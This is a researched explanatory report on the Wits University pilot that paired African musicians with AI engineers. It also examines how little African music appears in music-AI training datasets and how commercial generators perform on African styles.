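# The Wits AI and African Music pilot and the gap in music AI's training data

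## The pilot: who ran it, how teams were chosen and what they built

The AI and African Music Project was a six-month pilot in which the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg paired five African musicians with five African AI engineers to build prototypes for performing, archiving, teaching and producing African music. The pairs presented their software at the project's closing event at Wits on 16 April 2026. Charles Goldstuck, the music executive who funded the project, gave the keynote. He warned that African music is missing from the data that companies use to train generative AI, and that Africa could end up consuming the technology without having shaped it, as Tadek Szutowicz reported for TechCentral on 17 April.

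The warning is based on a technical claim that an AI system makes poor versions of any music that was rare in its training data. Whether that is plausible depends on how these systems learn.

### How a music generator learns

A music generator is an AI system that produces audio from a text prompt, lyrics or other audio. Its developers supply recordings instead of programming rules of harmony or rhythm, and a training program adjusts the system's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until its output resembles those recordings. The recordings and any text describing them are the training data.

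A digital recording is a list of measurements of a sound wave, tens of thousands for every second, and a model that generated them one by one would be very slow. Most systems therefore compress the audio first. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) works through the arithmetic for MusicGen, an open model from 2023 that handles audio at 32,000 measurements a second. An encoder splits the audio into frames of 640 measurements, which makes 50 frames a second, and describes each frame with four tokens. Each token is an entry number in a table of 2,048 entries. The first token describes the frame roughly, and the other three add finer and finer corrections. At 200 tokens a second, a 30-second clip takes 6,000 tokens instead of 960,000 measurements. A decoder turns the tokens back into sound.

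The generator works only on tokens. In training, it receives the opening of a real clip and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After many such adjustments, the parameters capture regularities in the recordings, such as which drum patterns tend to follow others or how sung phrases tend to end. To make new music, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

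Diffusion models are the other large family. During training, a program adds random noise to a compressed recording, and the network learns to estimate that noise so that the system can subtract it and reconstruct the recording. To generate a new piece, the system starts from pure noise and at each step removes some of the noise from the whole excerpt.

Connecting sounds to words also requires recordings paired with descriptions. Developers commonly train a separate model to convert both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that each recording's embedding is close to that of its description. A prompt then steers the generator towards sounds that were paired with similar words in training. Google's MusicLM uses a model called MuLan for this, which was trained on 44 million recordings. Good descriptions are scarce, and Modrzejewski and colleagues note that developers use language models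 to write more. They also note that most training collections are undisclosed, and that the documented ones under-represent most of the world's music.

### Why a rare style comes out wrong

Suppose that one recording in ten thousand is maskandi, a Zulu guitar style. Then roughly one correction in ten thousand comes from maskandi, and the parameters settle wherever they best predict the other 9,999 recordings. A user who types "maskandi" will still get a song, because the system always outputs something. But where the training data gave it little to go on, the output will drift towards the patterns that dominated the rest: a pop song's chords, perhaps, or the fixed tuning of a piano. (The proportion is invented. The mechanism is not.)

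Captions can also be too vague. A model can't learn what the word "maskandi" sounds like from a maskandi track captioned only as "upbeat African guitar". According to *Who Gets Heard?* (2025), a paper on fairness in music AI, training data rarely includes metadata such as a recording's place of origin, instruments, language or performance context. Without it, a model cannot distinguish a genre with local roots from a generic pattern. Developers may not notice the problem, because many of them measure how well a generator follows prompts using the same kind of embedding that steers it. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that the system and its score can then share a blind spot.

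Published findings mostly fit this account. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that audio generators rely on Western training data and do worse on under-represented traditions. Experiments in *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) found that generated music for African regions strayed further from real recordings than music for better-documented regions did. The evidence from models that listen to music and answer questions about it is weaker. In *CMI-Bench* (2025), two such models recognised the piano well but the bongo and harmonica badly, which the paper attributes to a bias towards Western instruments. That explanation hardly suits the harmonica, a European invention, and the result may have more to do with rare sounds in general than with where the instruments come from.

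### Fine-tuning

A model trained on too little of some kind of music can be improved by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. A large music generator can have billions of them, so this can require a lot of expensive hardware. A less expensive method freezes the original model and trains only small added modules called adapters.

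How well adapters work is less clear. Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025), in *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*, tested them on Hindustani classical music and Turkish makam, two traditions with melodic systems far from Western pop. Neither is African, but the method is not specific to India or Turkey. They used MusicGen and a diffusion model called Mustango, cut their recordings into 30-second pieces, and kept about 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of makam for training. Each caption, drawn from metadata, gave the melodic mode, rhythmic cycle and instruments. The adapters had between 2 million and 70 million parameters, at most about 5% of the size of the underlying model.

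Adapters of around 40 million parameters gave the best balance for MusicGen. Smaller ones could not capture the music's structure, and the largest sometimes made the output worse. Training the best MusicGen adapters took 20 to 22 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, while Mustango took about 45.

When the researchers put adapters into MusicGen's middle layers, the model often produced loud beeps or static, even for prompts that the original model had handled well. Adapters in the last layers added ornaments and microtonal phrasing while leaving the model's general musical ability intact.

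The quality of the results is harder to judge. For Hindustani music, Mustango scored 6.4 and MusicGen 10.0 on Fréchet audio distance, an automatic measure of how much a set of generated clips differs from a set of real ones (lower is better). The human listeners still preferred MusicGen, because Mustango's notes went out of pitch and alignment. There were only two listeners, and they ranked the adapted models against one another, which gives little idea of whether a trained Hindustani singer would accept any of the output.

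The 20 hours of computing should be manageable for a small African project, but the 157 to 209 hours of labelled recordings would be harder to get. Mehta and colleagues could take theirs from Dunya, a research collection of more than 1,300 hours that already had detailed metadata. A team that wants to work with the singing of a forest community in Cameroon will probably have to make the recordings itself, get permission for them and write the labels.

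### Who ran the pilot, and who could apply

Two parts of the university organised the pilot: the Wits Innovation Centre and the Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery (MIND) Institute, an AI research centre under Professor Benjamin Rosman. Professor Christo Doherty of the Innovation Centre led the project. Goldstuck, a South African-born Wits graduate who works in the United States and founded the company GoldState Music, funded it. Because he paid for an attempt to narrow the gap he warned of at the showcase, it would be useful to have figures from an independent source, though his funding is no reason to disbelieve him.

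The organisers had identified much the same problem before any team existed. In Wits University's call for applications, *Apply now for the exciting AI & African Music pilot project*, Doherty said that most AI tools learn from Western data and argued that African music could challenge and expand them. Rosman wanted Africa to be "a creator, not just a consumer" in the future of AI.

Wits invited proposals under four themes, which it set out in the guidelines for applicants, Wits University's *AI & African Music Project Pilot*:

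- using AI to co-create, perform and teach music with roots in African traditions
- recording, transcribing and preserving African works, from oral heritage to digital formats
- building AI tools, or adapting existing ones, for African sounds, languages and ways of working
- remixing and reimagining genres, with amapiano, Afrobeats and gqom (all popular dance or pop styles) among the examples

Applicants had to live permanently in an African country, work professionally in music and be free to travel to Johannesburg in November 2025 and again in April 2026. The guidelines also required African heritage, whereas the announcement required African nationality. Wits accepted applications only in English.

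The timetable was short. Downtown Music Africa's *Open Call* (2025) reported the scheme on 9 September, five days before the deadline for expressions of interest. Applicants who met that deadline had to attend an online briefing on 15 or 16 September and submit a full application by 23 September, with a project description of up to 500 words and links to past work.

These rules suited musicians with an online portfolio, good English and some practice at writing proposals, and village singers and instrumentalists could hardly have entered on their own. Traditional musicians instead took part as people whom the successful applicants recorded or worked with, so consent and payment are pressing issues for several of the prototypes. The selection criteria in the guidelines cover skills, regional relevance, regard for human creativity, novelty, scalability, market impact and experience, but do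 not mention consent or payment. Some teams later gave attention to consent and royalties, and they seem to have done so largely on their own initiative.

### Selection and money

More than 150 artists from over 20 countries expressed interest, according to Wits University's *Wits announces winners of AI & African Music Project*. Fifty applications went through technical and feasibility reviews and interviews, and five won.

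The selection panel had eight members. Most came from the music business or technology companies, among them the Congolese-born singer Tresor and Martha Huro, a former managing director of the streaming service Boomplay. The academics included Ritesh Ajoodha, who directs an explainable AI laboratory at Wits, and Aleksandra Teng Ma, a music AI researcher from the United States. The panel considered regional representation along with creativity and feasibility, but two of the five winning musicians were Kenyan and none came from North Africa.

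Each musician was to receive R30,000 (South African rand) a month, for four months according to the announcement, or for four to six according to the guidelines, with the exact length to be settled on selection. One musician would have received between R120,000 and R180,000, and all five between R600,000 and R900,000. The full cost of the pilot was higher, because those sums exclude travel, accommodation and a separate stipend for the engineers, which Wits described as limited.

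Applicants could propose their own engineer or have Wits allocate one. Every team also had a mentor, with monthly meetings and reports, and all the teams met regularly to compare progress and problems. They gathered in Johannesburg twice, for a launch workshop in November 2025 and for a closing workshop and the showcase in April 2026.

### The five teams

- Zazi, by Umlilo (South Africa) and Gideon Gyimah (Ghana): a tool that responds to an artist's voice, lyrics or ideas with African-inspired music.
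- The Bɛ̀bɛ̀i Engine, by Joshua Kroon (Cameroon) and Emmanuel Apetsi (Ghana): an AI instrument for live performance, made with the Baka community of Cameroon.
- Bina.ai, by Ehinome Ogbeide (Nigeria) and Muhigiri Ashuza Albin (Democratic Republic of Congo): a platform that generates songs and stories for young children.
- Heritage in Code, by Linda Nyabundi (Kenya) and Gebregziabihier Nigusie (Ethiopia): an archive of instrumental sounds, with a tool for blending them into new music and royalties for contributors.
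- TIMah AI, by Tora Nyamosi and Lawrence Moruye (both Kenya): an online archive of traditional Kikuyu music under rules of community consent.

Gyimah had built voice systems for banks and fine-tuned speech-recognition models for African languages. Nigusie worked on language processing and medical imaging, and Moruye on speech technology and recommender systems. None of the engineers' biographies in Wits University's *Project Teams* lists earlier work on a music generator. At least one musician, Nyamosi, already made part of his living producing AI-assisted tracks.

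### Doherty's case for experiment

Every team chose to work with indigenous music and the people who make it, though the call had left plenty of room for amapiano and Afrobeats. In *We brought together African musicians and AI*, an essay written five months into the project, Doherty said this slightly surprised him. He took it as a sign that the teams understood African music as having a social setting and meaning, and as more than an arrangement of sounds. Wits University's *The world is adapting to AI use in music* records a similar remark he made at the event.

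The description fits some of the projects better than others. The two archives and the Bɛ̀bɛ̀i Engine clearly start with traditional musicians. Zazi is closer to a studio tool for working artists, and Bina.ai draws on folktales and African rhythms to make new songs for children. All five avoid the easier course of asking a commercial generator for something African-sounding. Doherty thinks most earlier experiments in the field did that, and calls the results "quasi-African music".

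Doherty's larger argument is about how Africans should respond to AI. One response is to demand regulation that would protect African music from "data colonisation", the taking of a community's recordings for other people's profit. He does not reject regulation, but he thinks a debate confined to it leaves out what musicians might do with the technology. As precedent, he cites Black musicians who used the drum machine, the sampler and Auto-Tune in ways the inventors had not foreseen. Auto-Tune, for example, began as a discreet way to correct pitch and became a vocal style. He argues that African musicians will have a say in AI only if experimentation comes first and takes place on the continent.

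The history is a good argument for letting musicians experiment with new tools, but it is less help with the question that worries the regulators. A drum machine or a pitch corrector contains nobody else's performance, whereas a music generator depends on thousands of other people's performances. The sampler, which is also on Doherty's list, does copy other people's records, and using the copy inventively does not settle whether the original performer agreed to it or got paid. Several of the pilot's teams evidently saw this problem, because they included consent rules or royalties in their designs. Doherty praises the five projects for attending to revenue models that could bring indigenous musicians an income, though he gives no example of one that has done so yet.

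### Prototypes, and no published tests

The teams showed the audience prototypes in April, according to TechCentral, which also reported that the MIND Institute and the Innovation Centre would continue to support the teams. Music In Africa's *Wits showcase explores how AI is reshaping African music creation*, the fullest account from outside the university, covers the live demonstrations, including one in which Zazi produced a maskandi-inspired track with isiZulu vocals on the spot. It gives no test results, and a demonstration by a system's makers proves little beyond the fact that the software ran that day.

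Development continued after the pilot's funding ended. In an interview of 29 May 2026, Akademie Schloss Solitude's *Activating the polyphonic archive* (2026), Kroon still said that the Bɛ̀bɛ̀i Engine "will become a live performance tool". In November 2026 the project's home page, Wits University's *Beyond the Algorithm*, still described the teams as "deep into prototype development", although that wording may be out of date. The university's most recent news of the project, Wits University's *Innovative ideas for music and AI emerge in Hackathon* (2026), covers an October event with new teams and mentions the pilot only as its forerunner. Neither Wits nor any of the teams appears to have published an evaluation of the five prototypes, such as listening tests with Baka or Zulu musicians or error rates for the transcription of Kikuyu songs.

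## Counting the African music in research datasets

Goldstuck's warning raises the question of how much African music is in the data that music generators learn from. The most repeated answer is that 86% of the data comes from the Global North. That figure originated in *Missing Melodies*, which Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury posted in December 2024 and revised in August 2025. The same three researchers ran the adapter experiments on Hindustani music and Turkish makam. *Missing Melodies* counts research datasets, meaning collections of music that researchers describe in published papers, but not the private collections of commercial companies such as Suno and Udio.

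### How the researchers counted

The three began with an automated search of Google Scholar for terms such as "music generation" and "symbolic music", which returned about 5,000 papers. They kept about 800 from eleven AI and music conferences and organisations. They then read the titles and abstracts and identified 152 papers that proposed new datasets, which together contained more than a million hours of audio.

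For each dataset, they noted the hours, the genres and the region of the world. If a dataset had more than 10,000 hours, they checked the metadata of the individual files. They excluded datasets with too little detail on genre or region, which removed 7.9% of the datasets and 5,772 hours.

A second keyword search found 244 papers on making music with AI. The researchers assigned each paper to a region by its first author's institution, so a paper led by a Kenyan researcher at a French university counts as European, and an African second author does not affect the count.

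The method favours work published at large international venues. None of the eleven venues is an African conference, and the search would probably have missed any collection that an archive in Accra or Nairobi put online without a paper at one of them.

### Africa's 27.5 hours

The hours and paper counts below come from *Missing Melodies*, and the shares are calculated from them. The first three rows make up what the study calls the Global North.

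| Region | Hours of music | Share of hours | Papers on music generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6,127.9 | 53.4% | 70 |
| East Asia | 2,817.7 | 24.5% | 84 |
| America (without Latin America) | 921.8 | 8.0% | 75 |
| South Asia | 588.8 | 5.1% | 2 |
| Middle East | 569.9 | 5.0% | 5 |
| Latin America | 332.9 | 2.9% | 5 |
| Central Asia | 57.0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Oceania | 42.0 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Africa | 27.5 | 0.24% | 0 |

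The regions add up to about 11,485 hours. Africa's 27.5 hours would hold roughly 400 four-minute songs, for the whole continent.

Africa has about 16% of the world's population in the study's figures and about 1.9% of the songs counted in MusicBrainz, an online music database. The 1.9% is probably the fairer benchmark for people who build datasets, since they mostly work with music that is already online. Africa's 0.24% of the hours is about an eighth of what one would expect by that benchmark. The bigger drop, from 16% to 1.9%, happens before anyone builds a dataset, when nobody records, uploads or catalogues the music.

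These measures are rough, however. The table lists the same number of MusicBrainz songs, 945, for Africa and Central Asia, which could be a copying error. The listening figures the researchers took from SoundCharts, a music data service, are stranger. They show 4.49 billion listeners for African music, 2.38 billion for European music, and about 149 billion for American music, which is many times the number of people alive.

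None of the 244 papers has a first author at an African institution. For the Global South as a whole, the text gives 6% in one place and 12% in another. The table supports 6%, with 15 of the 244 papers.

### What half the papers work on, and how the field scores music

Of the surveyed papers, 51% are about symbolic music, which is stored as notes, often in the MIDI format, rather than as sound. *Who Gets Heard?* points out that MIDI defaults to Western scales and rhythms. The format leaves little room for microtones, rhythm without a regular metre, or heterophony, in which several performers vary the same melody at once. More hours of African audio would not help this research unless someone transcribed them first, and the transcription could lose much of what makes the music distinctive.

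Scoring has a similar problem. Fréchet audio distance, the measure used in the adapter experiments, relies on a neural network that turns sound into embeddings. Mehta and colleagues examined the training data of two such networks and found that guitar, drums and piano made up 52% of one collection and 68% of the other. This is weak evidence about Africa, because the nine instruments they compared include the sitar, the tabla and the bagpipes but no specifically African one, and "drums" could mean a rock kit or a Ghanaian drum ensemble.

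*A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (Kader and Karmaker, 2025) gives a clearer example: pitch histogram entropy, which measures how widely a piece spreads its notes across the available pitches. Researchers read a high value as a sign of an unstable key. That may work for a pop song, but it can count against microtonal, polyrhythmic or improvised music.

### The 99% with no region

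A more serious problem is that the 86% is a share of only about 1% of the audio. Mehta and colleagues present it in their abstract as a share of the total dataset hours, which they put at over a million. But it is a share of the region-labelled hours, meaning hours in datasets whose documentation gives the music's region of origin. The regional table adds up to only 11,485 hours, whereas the genre figures add up to about 1.1 million.

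The 5,772 hours that the researchers excluded are far too few to explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that large datasets usually have genre tags but seldom record where the music is from. Some entries in the researchers' online list, *Dataset Papers*, have no region, including a 177-hour collection of pop, rock, disco, jazz, country, classical and folk. In others, the region is only "Western".

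Nobody knows how much African music is in the remaining 1.09 million hours or so. It would be about 2,600 hours if the share there were also 0.24%, or about 20,000 if the share matched the 1.9% from MusicBrainz.

The labelled hours probably overrepresent non-Western music, because a researcher who collects Turkish makam will record that it is Turkish, while one who collects pop songs may not think to record that most of them are American. If so, the real share of the Global South is even lower than the table suggests. The genre figures fit this, since pop, rock, classical and electronic music make up nearly two-thirds of the total.

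But music with those tags could still be African. An Afrobeats song could easily be tagged as pop and a gqom track as electronic, so the 27.5 hours counted as African are best read as a minimum. The datasets could contain hundreds of hours of both genres under those other tags.

Such tracks would be of limited use for training a music generator, which needs specific captions as well as sound. *Who Gets Heard?* describes how datasets can separate "melodic house" from other dance music while grouping very different non-Western traditions as "world" or "ethnic".

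The million hours may also include some recordings more than once. MusicBench, for example, expands the roughly 5,000 samples in an earlier dataset, MusicCaps, to 37,000 and keeps the same lopsided mix of genres.

### Why another figure is 5.7%

Kader and Karmaker report that only 5.7% of the music in research datasets is non-Western. *Missing Melodies* puts the Global South's share at 14.6% in its abstract, though its regional table works out at 14.1%. Both figures cover the same six regions and come from surveys of 152 dataset papers, so the difference between 5.7% and 14.6% looks like a mistake.

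Kader and Karmaker quoted correctly, but from a different paper, *Music for All* (2025), by Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues. Its regional table gives the same hours as *Missing Melodies* for Europe, America and Africa, but 89 hours of South Asian music instead of 589, and 38 hours of Middle Eastern music instead of 570. Those two rows account for nearly all of the difference between the totals, which are 10,373 hours in *Music for All* and 11,485 in *Missing Melodies*. Neither table lists the collections that the extra hours came from.

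The higher figure, 570 hours in *Missing Melodies*, is easier to believe. *Music for All* reports obtaining 405 hours of Turkish makam for its experiments from Dunya, a research collection that also supplied the researchers' later work, and describes makam as music of the Middle East. That is more than ten times the 38 hours in its own Middle Eastern row, whereas 570 hours is large enough to include it.

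About a thousand extra hours thus more than doubled the Global South's share. Both papers list 27.5 hours for Africa, but that figure could have a similar gap. Dunya also contains Arab-Andalusian music, a classical tradition of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, which a cataloguer could reasonably put under either Africa or the Middle East.

### "94 percent Western data"

The figures lost precision when they were repeated. MBZUAI's *Identifying bias in generative music models* (2025), a news article from the researchers' university in Abu Dhabi, describes datasets with more than a million hours of music, nearly 94% of it Western and 0.3% African. But the 0.3% is 27.5 hours out of 10,373. Applied to a million hours, it would mean 3,000 hours of African music, which the researchers did not find. A caption in the same article also changes the 94% into a share of "training data".

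"Western" is also misleading here, because *Music for All* reaches 94% by counting East Asia as part of the Western world. East Asian music makes up about a quarter of its region-labelled hours, and European and American music makes up 68%.

In a 2026 report on AI and African musicians, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN said that over 86% of the training data for AI music generation comes from the Global North, citing research it did not name. It also quoted Gift Lubele, a South African entrepreneur: "Most AI systems are using about 94 percent Western data." Lubele gave no source either, and he has an interest in the matter because he founded Auraa, a music platform designed to include African languages and genres. The two figures closely match those in *Missing Melodies* and *Music for All*, so they probably came from those papers.

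But neither paper measured what "most AI systems" are trained on. *Who Gets Heard?* names Udio among the systems whose developers keep their training data closed. A company that collected music from the open web could have far more African pop than all the research datasets combined, and this count would not show it.

The count matters more to groups like the Wits teams, which can hardly license a record company's catalogue. They will find very little labelled African music in the research datasets.

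### Proposals and newer data

Mehta and colleagues recommend that music generators warn users when the training data for a genre is thin, and refuse to generate the genre when there is practically none. They consider African music effectively unrepresented, so under their rule a generator should often refuse to produce it. This would prevent a user who asks for maskandi from getting a pop song, but it would also deny African users a feature that other users have. Developers who don't know which recordings are African would also find the rule hard to apply.

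They also propose building the missing datasets, following Masakhane, a community project that works on machine translation for African languages. Music will probably be harder to collect than text, because performers may have rights in a recording and a community may not want it to circulate. *Who Gets Heard?*, which the same group published in November 2025, cites the earlier counts without adding a new one. It recommends that datasets document the artists, instruments, region, recording conditions and permissions. For sacred or sensitive music, it calls for consulting the community and obtaining consent.

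One open dataset with African material, described in *An Open Research Dataset of the 1932 Cairo Congress of Arab Music* (2025), has appeared since the first version of the count. The congress brought ensembles from Egypt, the Maghreb and Iraq to Cairo, where engineers recorded them. The paper also lists older open collections, including 338 recordings of Arab-Andalusian music and 1,266 Arabic clips with genre labels.

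All of these are collections of Arab music, so they would be little help to a team working on Zulu guitar or Baka singing. The Bɛ̀bɛ̀i Engine project has 37 hours of recordings from the Baka, a forest people, which is nearly ten hours more than the survey found for all of Africa.

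## Testing four commercial music generators on African styles

The count of 27.5 hours covers only research datasets, so it doesn't measure how well commercial music generators handle African music. Ahmet Solak and three colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the output of four such generators in *Bias beyond Borders*, posted in October 2025. They asked the generators for songs in the styles of artists from 79 countries, then measured how far the results were from those artists' real recordings. They call the collection GlobalDISCO.

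### How the researchers made 73,000 songs

The researchers began with 148,000 artists in MusicBrainz whose entries included a location and a link to a biography. They removed artists with only instrumental genres, which left 34,000, and then took at most 374 from any one country so that the best-documented countries would not dominate the sample. For comparison, they collected up to ten of each artist's most-viewed tracks on YouTube.

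Google's language model Gemini turned each artist's genres, instruments and biography into a short style prompt. It also wrote lyrics, using up to three of the artist's real songs as models, or only the biographical profile if the researchers had no real lyrics. One prompt given to the generator Mureka was "Congolese soukous, rumba soukous. Guitar, male vocals." (Soukous is a fast Congolese dance music with interlocking guitars, which grew out of Congolese rumba.)

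The other three generators were Suno, Udio and Riffusion. The final collection covers about 9,300 artists, with 73,792 generated tracks and 92,859 real ones. Every country has at least ten artists, but the number of generated tracks per country ranges from 75 to 2,861.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of songs

Generated soukous songs need to resemble real ones as a group, but no generated song has to match a particular real one.

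The researchers first turned each song into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers or more. Recordings that sound alike should get similar lists. They used three models, PANNs, CLAP and MuQ-MuLan. CLAP accepts only ten seconds of audio, so they moved a ten-second window along each track, one second at a time, and averaged the resulting embeddings.

Each song is now a point in a space with many dimensions, and each set of songs is a cloud of points. Fréchet audio distance (FAD) compares the centres and the spreads of the two clouds:

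$$\mathrm{FAD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is the average embedding of the real (r) or generated (g) songs. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the embeddings spread and in which directions, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower scores are better.

If the embedding were a single number, the FAD would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose that number measured how intricate the guitar playing is. Four real songs score 5, 5, 11 and 11, so their average is 8 and their standard deviation is 3. Four generated songs score 4, 4, 6 and 6, so their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 1. The FAD is 3² + 2² = 13. A second generator's songs score 7, 7, 9 and 9. Their average matches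 that of the real songs, but they vary too little, with a standard deviation of 1, so the FAD is 0² + 2² = 4.

FAD assumes each cloud is shaped like a bell curve, which may not be true of real music. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that it also tends to come out too high when a set is small. An African country with few artists in MusicBrainz could therefore look worse than the United States even if the generator were equally good at both countries' music.

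Kernel audio distance (KAD) has neither problem. It compares songs in pairs and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical embeddings. The score is the average similarity among the real songs, plus the average among the generated songs, minus twice the average between real and generated songs. If those averages are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.4. If both sets were samples of the same music, all three averages would be about equal and the score would be close to zero. Small sets make KAD noisier, but they don't raise it on average. Kader and Karmaker add that KAD agrees with human preferences better than FAD does.

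The raw KAD can't exceed 2, but the ETH scores go as high as 23.9, so the researchers must have multiplied them by a constant. A score of 12, for example, is useful only when compared with another score.

### The regional scores

These are the average KAD scores of the countries in each region, according to one of the three embedding models.

| Generator | Northern America | Eastern Asia | Northern Africa | Sub-Saharan Africa |
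|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka v6 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 15.5 |
| Suno v4 | 6.6 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Udio v1.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Riffusion FUZZ 0.8 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 9.8 |

The distance from real music was 1.7 to 3 times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa as for Northern America, and 1.6 to 2.1 times as large for Northern Africa. The other embedding models show a similar regional pattern, sometimes with a wider gap. On one of them, Udio scored 2.6 for Northern America and 10.2 for Northern Africa. FAD gave much the same results.

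The scores are less useful for ranking the generators. Riffusion looks best at Northern American music in the table, but with another embedding model it did worse than Udio, scoring 10.8 against 2.6. Udio consistently beat Mureka, however. Udio's songs for Sub-Saharan Africa were about as close to real recordings as Mureka's songs for Northern America, so the choice of generator can matter as much as the region.

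### Soukous and the drift towards pop and rock

The researchers also compared genres. For each region, they chose a genre that was common in one country and rare elsewhere, which for Sub-Saharan Africa was soukous. Most of these regional genres, including soukous, scored considerably worse than the ten most popular genres in the collection. K-pop and southern hip hop scored nearly as well as the popular genres, and the researchers note that both have large audiences and a lot of audio online.

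They then took the six regional genres with the worst scores and measured how far the generated songs were from real pop and rock. For five of the six, Mureka's songs were closer to pop and rock than to real recordings of the requested genre. Suno's opera and its ghazals, a form of sung poetry from South and West Asia, were closer to real pop than to real opera or ghazals. One would expect these results if a generator falls back on the patterns that dominated its training data.

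For soukous, the evidence of drift is mainly audio examples. The *Bias beyond Borders* sample page presents one song from each generator alongside a real track by the artist behind the prompt and the nearest pop or rock track. Human listeners confirmed that the generated songs were closer in style to the pop or rock. But the researchers chose these examples because they had gone wrong, and they don't report how many people listened or whether any of them knew soukous. The examples show that all four generators can drift, but not how often they do.

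Soukous is also a small sample of Africa's music, and the experiment gives no separate scores for maskandi, amapiano or gqom. If K-pop is a guide, the African styles with the most audio online may do much better than soukous, and AI-made songs have become hits in South Africa.

### Do poor scores mean missing data?

Eastern Asia's scores in the table are close to Africa's, although the region has a huge recording industry and accounts for about a quarter of the region-labelled hours in research datasets. On Riffusion's other two embedding models, it has the worst score of all 13 regions. These results complicate the obvious explanation for Africa's scores, which is that the generators learned from too little African music. Opera and Australian pub rock also did badly, though neither is short of recordings. K-pop, however, did well even though Eastern Asia did badly overall, which suggests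 that the amount of available audio does matter.

The embedding models could be part of the problem, because they too learned mostly from Western audio. In *Universal Music Representations?*, Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos (2025) tested how useful five audio models were for tagging recordings by genre, instrument and other traits. With a music-only version of CLAP, tagging scored 80 on a Western collection and 61 on South Indian classical music, on a scale where guessing scores 50. They tested no African music, and the ETH researchers used a different version of CLAP, but there is little reason to expect that version to represent Congolese guitar well.

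It is hard to tell which way this would bias the result. A model that cannot distinguish soukous from generic guitar pop with an African flavour would place them close together, making the generator's output seem closer to real soukous than it is. A model that is sensitive to sound quality could have the opposite effect, because many of the most-viewed soukous tracks may be transfers from old records or cassettes, while a generator produces clean modern sound. Some of the measured distance could therefore come from tape hiss. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2023) points out that FAD assumes a high-quality reference set. Old recordings might also help to explain the poor scores for opera.

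Gemini's prompts and lyrics are another possible cause. Kruspe (2025), in *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and Mixtral to list top musicians and rate different countries' music, and both strongly favoured Western countries. Kruspe did not test Gemini, and in the music generator test Gemini worked from a profile of each artist, which left less room for a similar bias. But the profile of a poorly documented artist contains little detail. One soukous prompt for Udio included the words "International, African Traditions, Central African", which could describe almost any music from the region.

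The lyrics may also be faulty. They span 147 languages, but only 18 have more than 100 artists in the collection. Gemini may have written clumsy lyrics in languages such as Lingala or Wolof, and a generator could mispronounce even good lyrics. Either fault would make a song less similar to real recordings, even if the generator handled the guitars and drums well. The researchers used software to identify the languages and report no check by native speakers.

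A generator may also have learned a sound without connecting it to the right words. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) attributes MusicGen's bias to its English-trained text encoder and finds no evident gap in the sounds the model can produce. The study used only four prompts, all about tastes, so it is weak evidence about any musical style. But if a generator has learned the sound of soukous without connecting it to the name, more recordings would help little without captions that name the style.

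The researchers left out purely instrumental artists, including musicians known only for mbira or kora instrumentals, so the scores don't cover music that may be even harder for a generator. However, variety within a region's music can raise its distance. If a country's musicians work in many unrelated styles, a generator with a narrow range will miss more of them. FAD doesn't adjust for this variety, but KAD may partly do so, because researchers commonly scale its similarities by the median distance between real recordings, as in *SsgCaps* (2026), a paper on synthetic sound scenes.

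The paper lacks a simple control that compares real songs by half of a country's artists with real songs by the other half. That comparison would have shown roughly what score a perfect generator would get.

The regional gap is probably real, since it appears across four generators, three embedding models and two measures. Missing recordings are a likely cause, but the scores can't separate their effect from that of poor captions, bad lyrics or old tape. The scores also don't measure how bad the songs sound. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) notes that even a statistically significant difference in a distance score may be inaudible. A blind listening test with Congolese musicians would be more informative than another distance score.

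### What has replaced the tested versions

The researchers used the generators between April and August 2025, and the products have since changed. *From Prompting to Describing* (2026) lists Suno 5.5 and Udio 4.0 Allegro as the versions available in April 2026. Riffusion became Producer.ai. On 9 September 2026, Suno introduced v6 and two variants and said it would retire all its earlier models. In *Introducing v6* (2026), its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, promised polished music "across every genre and style" but gave no test results.

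Newer tests mostly measure which system people prefer overall. For *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), professional raters compared pairs of songs without knowing which system had made them. They preferred Qwen-Music to Mureka V8 58.3% of the time and to Suno V5.5 50.3% of the time, the latter nearly a tie. A system could do well on such a test and still turn soukous into pop. Nobody appears to have repeated the regional comparison with the current commercial versions. In June 2026, *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* still described standard cross-cultural benchmarks as limited.

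### What generators produce across thousands of prompts

*MADLIBS* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, November 2026) examines what music generators produce across a very wide range of prompts, without reference to regions. The researchers tested three open models, MusicGen, ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm 1.2, and no commercial ones. They had hoped to include Google's Lyria, but limits on its use prevented a test at that scale.

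The researchers wrote prompts in five ways and drew 10,000 from each. One method left the prompt blank. Another combined a mood, a style and an instrument, as in "tense lo-fi hip hop featuring acoustic guitar", and allowed only 64 combinations. The other three filled sentence patterns with musical vocabulary, and one of these produced 10,000 different prompts. All the output was instrumental. For comparison, they drew 10,000 tracks from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed music by human artists.

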